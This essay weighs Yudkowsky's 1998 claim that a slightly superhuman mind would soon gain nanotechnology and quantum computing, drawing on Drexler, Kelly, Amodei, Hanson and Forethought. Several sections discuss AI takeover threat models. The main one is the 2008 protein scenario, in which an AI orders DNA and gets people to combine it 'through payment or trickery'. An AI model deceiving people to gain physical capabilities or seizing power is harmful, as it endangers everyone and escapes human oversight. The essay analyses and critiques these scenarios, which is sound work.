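# Nanotechnology and quantum computing as the technologies expected soon after human-level intelligence

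## The 1998 claim and what its terms mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, expected a mind slightly smarter than a human to have nanotechnology and quantum computing within its reach. He used "nanotechnology" to mean machinery that builds things by putting atoms where a design calls for them. A quantum computer works on quantum states instead of ordinary bits. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote the essay. Two years later he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

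His subject was the singularity, which has several definitions. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word in 1993 as a name for the point at which minds smarter than ours appear and we can no longer foresee events. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gives "the old definition" as just the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include speed in their definition, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. People dispute the speed, and the two technologies are relevant to it because a mind that can only think has to wait for the rest of the world to catch up.

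Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that there are "immediately obvious fast-infrastructure technologies (i.e. nanotech and quantum computing) soon ...", where "it" is the neighbourhood of human intelligence. "Soon" here means slightly above the human level of intelligence, not a few years later. The "i.e." means that these two technologies are the whole list, not examples. He gives no argument for either at that point, and he begins the next sentence by granting that he could be wrong.

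The half-sentence comes in a list of sixteen "zone barriers", reasons why superintelligences (minds that greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field) might leave the human world more or less as it is. The eleventh, "Bottlenecks", is that progress in machine intelligence might stall. If it stalled just above the human level, the result would be "Mildly Transhuman" beings with gigantic memories and amazing speed but basically human smartness. Yudkowsky rates this "slightly plausible", but a few lines later calls it an improbability verging on blasphemy. He cites the two technologies as a reason why progress would not stall at that level.

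### The exchange with Max More

Entry eleven refers back to the essay's opening, a reply to Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in the transhumanist movement of the 1990s. Both men were taking part in an online colloquium on Vinge's idea. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically smarter. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and human cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He asked why a machine of the same ability should do better. It might think faster, but a community of researchers can also do a great deal of thinking by dividing the work.

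More also expected the effects of superintelligence to be gradual even if it arrived suddenly, because physical change takes time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics already exist. In his half-sentence, Yudkowsky in effect denies that this exception is remote.

Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the jump the best objection anyone had raised. His main answer was that a program with every human ability would surpass humans, because it would combine human judgement with machine speed. He gave the example of a Kasparov with Deep Blue built in, who wonders how to get his queen to a certain square and blinks out for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue searches a million moves. He made the same argument about programming. Humans have no special faculty for reading code, rather as if they had to do geometry without a visual cortex, but an AI could have one. It would then be a better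 programmer than its makers and could work on its own code.

Yudkowsky then made a stronger case for More's position than More had. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence but could also mark a barrier for every mind. He replied that human brains are wired by a genetic process, whose ability doesn't depend on how intelligent the resulting person is. The human plateau is therefore evidence about that process, and only weak evidence about a program that understands and rewrites its own design. This seems right, but it removes a reason to expect a barrier without showing that none exists. Yudkowsky twice repeats that More could be right.

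### Intelligence, efficiency and power

The reply is based on a small model of how a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a human and improves itself, would develop. The model's three quantities are power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program's code gets out of a given amount of power. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and intelligence raises efficiency because a smarter program can write better code for itself.

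Whether this loop can raise intelligence without limit depends on how much further intelligence each gain produces. In a simplified model, each added unit of intelligence lets the program improve its code enough to gain *r* more units. A first gain of 1 then grows to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. The total is twice the first gain for *r* = 0.5 and ten times for *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky makes the same point using the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence. The program hits a bottleneck where the slope flattens, and reaches what he calls the Transcend Point where the slope is steep enough for each gain to produce another at least as large. The slope can change, so a program might stall, break through and stall again.

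All of that is software running on fixed hardware. In the short term, computing power is either constant or capped, even if the cap is the entire Internet. A program that has run out of software improvements can wait for people to build faster chips. In 1998 that meant waiting for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky thought an AI could stay at the human level through two or three doublings, and he put the longest plausible wait at ten years.

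Fast infrastructure removes the wait for new hardware. Once the program is smart enough to improve circuit design or help with molecular-scale manufacturing, it can increase its own power, and the new hardware restarts the self-improvement that better code could no longer sustain. Yudkowsky reserves the name Singularity Point for this stage, when each gain in intelligence raises both efficiency and power.

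If the technologies require intelligence just above the human level, a program that stalls near that level can resume improving on its own. If they require far more intelligence, or decades of laboratory work however clever the designer, the program depends on hardware supplied by humans. Yudkowsky estimated that a program would hit a bottleneck below the human level, then improve sharply, quickly pass humans and stop at a level sufficient for "rapid infrastructure". That stopping level does not follow from his model, because its three quantities do not determine how smart a mind must be to build a molecular factory. He presented the whole page as a series of educated guesses.

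### How the term changed after 1998

A later passage in *The Plan to Singularity* mentions only nanotechnology, not quantum computing. In it, Yudkowsky distinguishes the level of intelligence an AI needs to take over leadership of its own project from the level it needs to create "rapid infrastructure", or nanotechnology. He thought an AI would very probably reach both levels at almost the same time.

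Yudkowsky (2008) gives the fullest definition of rapid infrastructure in a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he describes it as "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". He argues that molecular nanotechnology qualifies because its elementary operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of the precise parts it needs to copy itself. Once an AI has such means, he says, events happen on the AI's timescale rather than ours. He imagines a route to molecular nanotechnology that begins with proteins, and he allows for "other rapid infrastructure" but doesn't name any.

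By that definition a quantum computer would not count, since it manipulates nothing outside itself. In 1998 the missing ingredient was computing power, and anything that supplied a lot of it quickly could pass as infrastructure. By 2008 the stress had moved to acting on the world. It stayed there: in an interview that Johannes C. Mayer, in a comment on *Being at peace with Doom*, quotes without a date, Yudkowsky speaks of wanting "fast infrastructure in the real world" because human hands are glacially slow, and for the means he sends listeners to Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. (A joke about partisans of Bing, presumably Microsoft's chatbot, suggests 2023 or later.)

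He also treated the matter as open. When he returned to the loop in 2013, his outline in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* included the question of whether the technologies of sensing and manipulating would be a bottleneck for faster thinkers, and how large a one. More had raised the same question fifteen years earlier, as his second doubt.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler, an engineer, worked out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, more technically, in *Nanosystems* (1992). He now calls it atomically precise manufacturing. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), interview notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he describes it as using arrays of nanoscale devices to guide the motion of reactive molecules, and so turn simple, cheap molecules into a very wide range of products. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms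 across.

The central chemical step is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and steer the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece. An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would build structures this way, possibly including copies of itself. Drexler once used the heading "universal assembler", but he also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and he complains that critics attacked the impossible claim that they could.

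His later design resembles a factory more than a swarm of tiny robots. A nanofactory, which nobody has built, would be a box, desktop-sized or larger, full of specialised molecular machinery. It would take in small molecules and a data file and put out a finished object, and it could make the parts of another nanofactory. "Fast" here means about 100 million reactions a second, which is the design rate for a device fed by a conveyor carrying parts spaced one nanometre apart at ten centimetres a second.

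Most of what is now called nanotechnology does not involve assemblers. Manufacturers put fine mineral particles into sunscreen and carbon nanotubes into plastics. These nanomaterials get their useful properties from their small size, but manufacturers make them in bulk, without machines that place each atom. A flourishing nanomaterials industry is therefore poor evidence that assemblers are near.

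### Qubits and quantum computers

Yudkowsky never defined quantum computing in the 1998 essay. The closest he comes is a remark about how wasteful ordinary matter is. A basketball in flight, he writes, uses septillions of quantum-computing elements to perform a simple integral, and a better arrangement would yield a simulated basketball with an octillion teraflops to spare. He seems to mean raw processing power, packed into matter as densely as physics allows, whereas physicists use the term for something more specific.

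An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as an ion with two energy levels, and quantum mechanics lets it be in a combination of them, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

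A quantum computer puts its qubits through a sequence of controlled operations and then measures them. In a loose sense it tries every answer at once, but measurement returns only one string of *n* bits, picked at random according to the amplitudes, so trying everything is no use by itself. The operations must also make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers build up. People know how to choose such operations for some problems but not for others. Real qubits also make errors, so engineers distinguish a physical qubit, one noisy unit of hardware, from a logical qubit, one reliable unit encoded in many physical ones.

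### Moving matter and computing

Nanotechnology would move matter and could make physical things, including computers. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a nanofactory could fit a one-gigahertz, 32-bit computer with a few megabytes of storage into a cubic micron, about a thousandth of the volume of a human cell. A cubic centimetre has room for a trillion of these, before allowing for wiring, energy supply or cooling. A quantum computer only computes, so it might help a chemist choose which molecule to make but could not make it.

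In Yudkowsky's loop, quantum computing could add to the mind's power, while nanotechnology could add to its power and also let it build physical things. The claim therefore depends much more on nanotechnology. Molecular factories could still make ordinary processors in enormous numbers if quantum computers turned out to help with only a few kinds of problem, but quantum computers could not do the work of molecular factories if those turned out to be impossible.

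## The case that a smarter mind would soon have both

By 1998 Drexler and Vinge had already published parts of an argument for Yudkowsky's claim, and he supplied much of the rest over the next 27 years. For nanotechnology, the argument has five premises:

1. Known physics permits machines far better than any that people or evolution have produced.
2. A good enough designer can work out such machines from known physics before anyone is able to build them.
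3. Existing laboratories can make the first crude molecular tools.
4. Each generation of tools can build a better one.
5. A fast mind would lose little time between the steps.

The first four would show that a smarter mind could eventually get molecular nanotechnology. Whether it could do so soon depends on the fifth and on how well the mind can design in advance, because each failed design requires another round in the laboratory. The case for quantum computing is separate and much shorter.

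### What physics permits

Living cells already contain molecular machines, so such machines are possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, start from this fact in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An alga is a solar-powered factory about a micron wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Each alga contains ribosomes, molecular machines that string amino acids together into proteins in whatever order the genetic instructions specify. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some proteins are enzymes, which help build other materials such as bone and wood.

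Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is an inefficient way to design things. By their figures, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent, a large advantage, takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has trouble making several changes at once. If five genes help only in combination, and a tenth of the population carries each of them, one individual in 100,000 has all five. So old designs persist, such as the nerve in giraffes that runs from the brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the voice box.

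Proteins are also a weak building material, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution uses proteins because they are easy to vary. A random change to a loosely held molecule often gives a slightly different molecule that still works. An engineer doesn't need that property and can use stronger materials.

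Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a nanomedicine researcher, designed on paper in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron across, which Freitas planned to fill to 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he calculated its walls could withstand. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares think this exact design might well fail. They claim only that some design would outperform the natural cell by a factor in the hundreds, so a sceptic has to rule out every possible design.

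Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a forecast, based on biology and simple physics, that did well. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck a two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. A two-terabyte memory card now holds a 57th of that amount of information in a storage element about five times as wide as Feynman's speck. But getting from the lecture to the card took more than sixty years and a vast industry, so the example is evidence about what physics permits, not about how fast anyone gets there. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that even if something is physically possible, engineers may not be able to do it.

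This first premise has the best support of the five. Its modest form, that machines much better than cells are possible, is hard to deny. But cells only show that protein machinery can copy itself in water. The support for the hard, dry machinery that Drexler has in mind comes from his calculations in *Nanosystems*.

### Designing machines before anyone can build them

In the 1960s I. J. Good, a British statistician, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid us at all intellectual activities would design better machines than we do. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and gave a reason why the designs would also come quickly. Animals can test a change only by living with it, so they adapt no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can simulate "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times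 faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran such simulations faster still would outpace us as we outpaced the animals. He cites Drexler on how far technology might go but says little about nanotechnology himself.

Drexler had made a more specific argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986) about what he called automated engineering. He separated technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which deals with people. An engineering program can propose designs and check them against physical law without being able to hold a conversation, and Drexler thought programs could become very good at this long before they resembled a person. He expected such programs to speed up the development of assemblers, and assemblers to build much faster computers for the programs to run on.

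He also estimated that an artificial brain with molecular electronics could think about a million times faster than a human one. He expected assemblers to build that hardware, so in his account this speed depends on nanotechnology and can't be what first makes it possible.

Drexler argues that people can design a machine in detail before they can build it, because they can choose a design they are able to analyse. An example in Yudkowsky's (2006) draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this, although he uses it for a different purpose. A civil engineer can't predict how every conceivable structure would behave, but she only has to find one bridge whose behaviour she can predict, and then add a safety margin. Similarly, Drexler analysed a computer made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale, not because they were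 fast. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing and others worked out much of the theory of computers before anyone could build a modern one.

I think this argument is much stronger on what could be built than on how to build it. Drexler was free to describe whatever finished machine was easiest to calculate, so he could choose stiff diamond parts. The first tools have to be made in today's laboratories from soft molecules moving around in water, and their designers must take that chemistry as it is. AI programs have become far better at predicting the shapes of proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is not enough to make a working machine. Drexler argued that people can design the end product in advance. The further claim that a mind could also plan the steps to reach it, with little trial and error, is closer to an assumption.

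### The 2008 protein scenario

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a human civilization that is locked in a box and can affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few microns a second. Its people would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. He says that a very fast mind in our world would be in the same position, and that the first kind of fast arm that comes to mind is molecular nanotechnology.

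Yudkowsky then describes "one imaginable fast pathway" to molecular nanotechnology. The mind learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories over the internet. It gets somebody to combine the products, through payment or trickery, and the proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular device that can follow outside instructions. That device builds a better one, and the process repeats until the mind has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky estimates that all this would take about a week once the mind has mastered protein folding.

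One premise is that existing laboratories are enough to get started. Yudkowsky supports it with the fact that firms were already selling made-to-order DNA in 2008, so a mind with an internet connection and some money could have placed an order. The argument is weaker on what the order would produce. Yudkowsky says that the proteins would form a programmable device, but he doesn't describe one or give a calculation for it. Ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can take instructions and build things, but they work inside cells with a lot of help, including from the small molecules that carry each amino acid to them.

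The other premise is that each generation of tools can build the next. The 2008 chapter gives this a single sentence, but the 2025 supplement argues for it. Since proteins can make bone and wood, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, suitable proteins could also make tiny arms that handle single atoms, and those arms could work with materials much stronger than protein. They call this "almost certainly possible". They say no such arm exists in nature because evolution keeps only what is useful at every stage, and half an arm is of no use to an organism. This answers the objection that evolution would have found such an arm if it were possible. But an assembler is much more than a material like bone or wood, and the argument doesn't show how proteins would make the first one.

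Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, retold the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) and credited it to Yudkowsky. He used it to illustrate what a mind with superhuman research skill might do. The book brought the scenario to many more readers than the original chapter had.

### How much time a fast mind would lose

Yudkowsky's imagined mind thinks a million times faster than ours, so a year of thought would take it 31 seconds. He concludes that physics allows this speed in a brain of ordinary size, because the human brain is slow and inefficient. Its fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for an irreversible step of computation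 at room temperature.

That is a claim about what is physically possible, and the first smarter-than-human AI might fall far short of it. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares used a lower figure. They expect machine superintelligences to reach at least 10,000 times human speed on existing computer hardware.

Yudkowsky argues that no law of nature makes physical operations slow, in reply to the common objection that a mind can't affect the world faster than human hands can carry out its orders. Molecules interact within femtoseconds or picoseconds (quadrillionths or trillionths of a second), and Drexler's molecular arms would perform over a million operations a second. Bostrom argues similarly in *Superintelligence* that a very fast mind would want to work with very small limbs, because they can move faster than large ones. But these speeds require nanotechnology, and a mind still trying to develop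 it would have to wait for deliveries of materials at the usual speed.

Suppose a project takes people ten years of thinking and two years of waiting for deliveries, reactions and tests. A mind a million times faster does the thinking in about five minutes, and a mind 10,000 times faster does it in about nine hours. Either way, the project still takes about two years, which is six times faster than before. Lowering the assumed speedup from a million to 10,000 therefore barely weakens the fast view, which depends instead on shortening the two years of waiting. A clever enough mind might do that by choosing better experiments, running many of them at once, or skipping those whose results it can already predict.

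The week in the 2008 scenario leaves almost no time for failed attempts, so Yudkowsky must be assuming the designs work almost at once. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares say their best guess is that figuring out such engineering looks mostly like a cognitive challenge, and they don't expect testing to take very long. The supplement discusses experiments at more length elsewhere.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, once listed seven possible limits on how fast an intelligence could amplify itself, including economic growth, available hardware, the gathering of empirical information and delays due to the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replies to that list and concludes that none of the seven is likely to be much of an obstacle.

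For thinking to replace experiments, a mind would have to be better than ours as well as faster. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. This is a problem for the 1998 claim, which was about minds only slightly smarter than humans. The 2008 and 2025 versions describe a much more capable mind, so even if they are right, they don't show that a slightly smarter one could develop these technologies.

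Some people expect a fast transition, though not as fast as Yudkowsky's week. The abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, raises the possibility that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, progress would be 25 times as fast, but there would still be time for a great many experiments.

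Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, describes a more gradual path in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agrees with Drexler about what physics permits and defends him against critics in the book, but he expects nanotechnology and AI to advance together, each helping the other. For instance, tiny robots would scan living brains from the inside, and engineers would use the scans to build better AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects medical robots of this size, now for the 2030s. His forecast requires the two technologies to arrive at about the same time, but it doesn't depend on a smarter mind quickly inventing nanotechnology.

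### In what sense the scenario is a lower bound

Yudkowsky offered the protein route only as a method he could think of, never as a forecast. In the 2008 chapter he adds that he might come up with a better one if he had thousands of years to think. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he calls much the same story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone if it had no desire to spare them.

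The same reasoning applies in chess. If I can see a forced checkmate in five moves, a grandmaster in my seat could win in five moves or fewer, though I can't predict her moves because she may see something better. Likewise, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do at least as well as the best plan he has found, whatever it actually does. But if I've missed a defense to my checkmate, the grandmaster might need twenty moves to win, or might be losing. The protein route, too, is a lower bound only if its steps are feasible, including the programmable device that nobody has described.

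In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he picks nanotechnology as his example because people have analysed in detail what looks physically attainable. That analysis is mostly Drexler's, and it concerns the finished machines. It is good support for a lower bound on what nanotechnology could do, but much weaker support for a lower bound on how fast a mind could get it, which is what the 1998 claim is about.

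The 2008 chapter also warns that every detail added to a story makes the whole story less probable, although people often feel the opposite. If each of the scenario's five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. Yudkowsky answers that a clever mind takes another path if one is blocked, like a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to gain control of a computer. Three independent routes, each with a one-in-three chance, would give it about a 70 percent chance of success.

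These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If every route needs a long series of experiments, adding routes helps very little. The alternatives that Yudkowsky mentions, such as a quicker courier or electric fields that steer chemical reactions, don't obviously avoid that problem.

He does have a more general reason to expect that some route exists. In the 2006 draft he points out that early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and gave no sign that they would one day drive tanks. He answers the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns are themselves a product of intelligence. This persuades me that intelligence leads to powerful tools, but it is a weak reason to think that it does so within a week, since our species took a very long time to get from stone tools to guns and learned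 most of what it knows by trying things.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky says he tends to assume arbitrarily large jumps in intelligence partly out of caution, because a safety plan that works against an extremely capable AI will also work against a weaker one. He also considers large jumps probable. Still, some of the chapter's confident-sounding forecasts may be deliberately pessimistic assumptions rather than estimates.

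By 2025 he and Soares put less weight on nanotechnology. They say their guess about it isn't critical to the book's argument, and the book's takeover story deliberately avoids giving the AI any general ability to build with atomic precision. They think a superintelligence would win without it. Doubts about molecular factories therefore don't weaken their conclusion about danger, but this doesn't settle whether the factories would come soon.

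### The thinner case for quantum computing

Nobody seems to have argued for the quantum computing half of the 1998 claim at comparable length. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter lists quantum computing among the things a millionfold faster brain would not require, and the 2025 supplement describes a future of molecular machines without it.

Kurzweil included quantum computers in his 2005 survey of what might come after the flat silicon chip. He thought they would suit certain special problems, but his forecasts of machines with the computing power of a brain didn't depend on them. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon thought the early doubts about whether quantum computers could work had been overcome. But they found it hard to predict whether the machines would contribute much to AI, because that depended on insights into quantum algorithms, which are difficult to foresee.

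Quantum computers are physically possible, and a smarter mind could presumably help solve the remaining engineering problems. A quantum computer would add to the mind's computing power. It might also simulate molecules more accurately than ordinary computers can, so the mind could design the first molecular tools with fewer failed attempts. This second use seems more promising because it would help with the weakest part of the case for nanotechnology.

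The first premise of this case, that physics permits the machines, had good support by 2012. The rest is mostly assumption. A smarter mind would have one real advantage in quantum computing, since it could look for algorithms by thought alone, without a laboratory. But it could find a fast quantum algorithm for a given problem only if one exists. It would also need the hardware, which people have to manufacture and test at the ordinary speed of laboratories.

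## The case that experiments and industry would set the pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, agrees with Yudkowsky about most of what machines could become. He wrote in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his site The Technium, that nothing seems to rule out a machine as smart as a person or, probably, a smarter one. He thought it might well emerge before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after.

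Kelly was attacking a page from Yudkowsky's institute with an early version of the protein scenario, in which the proteins arrive by FedEx within two days. He thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. He calls the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem will solve it "thinkism," and he found an example in the page's remark that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think.

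Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because biologists haven't yet made the necessary observations. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Simulations can run faster, but checking them against the real thing takes time too. Kelly expects a very smart AI to speed science up and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that it would bring instant discoveries in its first hour or its first year.

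Kelly's objection is weaker against nanotechnology than against a cure for ageing, but it still applies. His examples come from fields where nobody knows the relevant facts, whereas physicists have known the laws that govern atoms and chemical bonds since the 1920s. The hard part is working out what those laws imply for a large structure that heat is constantly shaking. A better thinker therefore has more established knowledge to reason from than in the study of ageing. But exact calculation is feasible only for small molecules, so engineers have to test their approximations against experiments, as Kelly says.

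### Where more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to say more exactly what a very capable AI would have to wait for. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can run laboratory equipment through a computer. He then asks how much good the extra intelligence would do. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he expects a world with abundant intelligence to run short of other things:

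- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.
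- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow the use of inventions that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen with time. An AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. The limits would slow an AI badly at first, but it would then find more and more ways around them, except where they come from the laws of physics.

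Amodei also gives evidence that thinking is often the scarce input. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. So he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

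He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both would be at least 100 times faster than now. This is because he expects a roughly constant delay while researchers go through the minimum number of rounds of experiment and hardware design needed to learn what they can't deduce. In his view, one year is too short for those rounds, but a great deal of work could go on in parallel afterwards.

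One commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks, especially since AIs could become far more capable than the ones Amodei describes. Amodei expects AI to improve AI, but he thinks this matters less than people imagine because the other limits would remain. He admits that his numbers are guesses, and they are about biology. If they also held for nanotechnology, a technology 50 years away at the human pace would take about five.

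### Why one project can't replace an economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a brilliant project would mainly lack the contributions of everyone outside it. A chip maker buys lenses, gases, software and electricity from other firms, which have suppliers of their own, and it could not replace them all. In a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson complained that futurists keep imagining small self-sufficient groups, such as in space colonies or around home nanofactories, even though people have become more dependent on distant strangers as technology has advanced.

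In November 2008 Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found tools that improve one another, as when a better computer helps design a better machine tool, which helps make a better computer. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but the improvements usually run out soon. He counted at most three cases in human history that had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

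Hanson describes the larger pattern in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Humanity's doubling time was about a quarter of a million years under foraging and about a thousand years under farming, and is about 15 years under industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling had taken before it. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 the first time and about 67 the second. Another drop of either size would bring it to between three weeks and three months. Two past transitions are not much to extrapolate from, but they show that Hanson's view of history is compatible with very fast growth. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could achieve such growth ahead of all others.

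### The 2008 exchange over nanotechnology

Yudkowsky took up the question on the same blog, in a post called *Total Nano Domination*. He began with a fact that favoured Hanson. People use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has ever built up a lead in computing large enough to take over the world. He explained that anyone who improves software still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and can't improve either from outside.

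Molecular nanotechnology might end this dependence. A molecular factory would use atoms as its parts, and if it could build solar cells, it could also supply its own energy. The more of its own inputs a project makes, the more each improvement speeds up the next. This is Yudkowsky's best reply to the UberTool story, because it gives a physical reason why one technology could let a small group do without the world economy.

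He then raised several objections to his own argument. A machine might make 90 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside, so no country would suddenly have self-replication while the rest had nothing. A group that got replicating machines a week early would still have to design the weapons, or anything else it wanted the machines to build. He was willing to believe in a gradual ascent in which nobody gains a sudden advantage, mainly because engineering is so hard even when manufacturing is easy. He criticized Drexler's *Nanosystems* on this point, for assuming that parts fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

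This is a large concession, because the protein scenario leaves out debugging. The concession is consistent with that scenario only because Yudkowsky was talking about human engineers and thinks a superintelligence would need far less trial and error.

His worry returned when he considered faster minds. In his scenario, many countries have nanotechnology, and one is the first, by a single day, to run copies of human researchers as software. The copies upgrade themselves to a million times human speed within a couple of hours. At that speed, they would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The leading country could publish its method, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run such minds ten times faster still.

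Hanson replied a few days later in *Total Tech Wars*. He granted that one group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough in copying brains when computers were already cheap. But he saw nothing in the technology itself that would lead a rich group to conquer others. People can describe any big invention as a total war, he wrote, and it becomes one as soon as a powerful group believes that. In peaceful societies, firms with a new technology usually sell it and keep buying from others. He thought anyone who expected this technology to be different had to explain why.

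That is a good reply about what people would choose to do, but Yudkowsky's scenario was about what they could do. Hanson's point about suppliers is a stronger reply to that. A factory that makes a share *s* of its own inputs can build 1/(1 − *s*) dollars' worth of machinery for each dollar of parts it buys, which is 10 dollars at 90 percent and 100 dollars at 99 percent. A project that makes almost everything itself could therefore grow a lot before its suppliers held it back, but it would still depend on them until it could make the last few parts too.

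### Ordinary factories first

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought accept that experiments would slow an AI down, but still expect very fast change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued until AI effort equalled the human total.

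They estimate progress from research effort using a model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In the model, a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. To allow for experiments and equipment, they round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold, which is still a thousand times more than the adjusted requirement.

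MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why experiments wouldn't use up that margin. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. In some fields they could use simulations or old data instead. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance.

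But the tenfold allowance for experiments is an assumption, and it is much of what Kelly would dispute. If research needs experiments as an air force needs planes, then beyond some point extra thinking adds nothing, even with a margin of a thousand. The point about averages also doesn't show that nanotechnology would arrive soon, because mathematicians and computer scientists could make a century of progress in a decade while nobody got any closer to an assembler.

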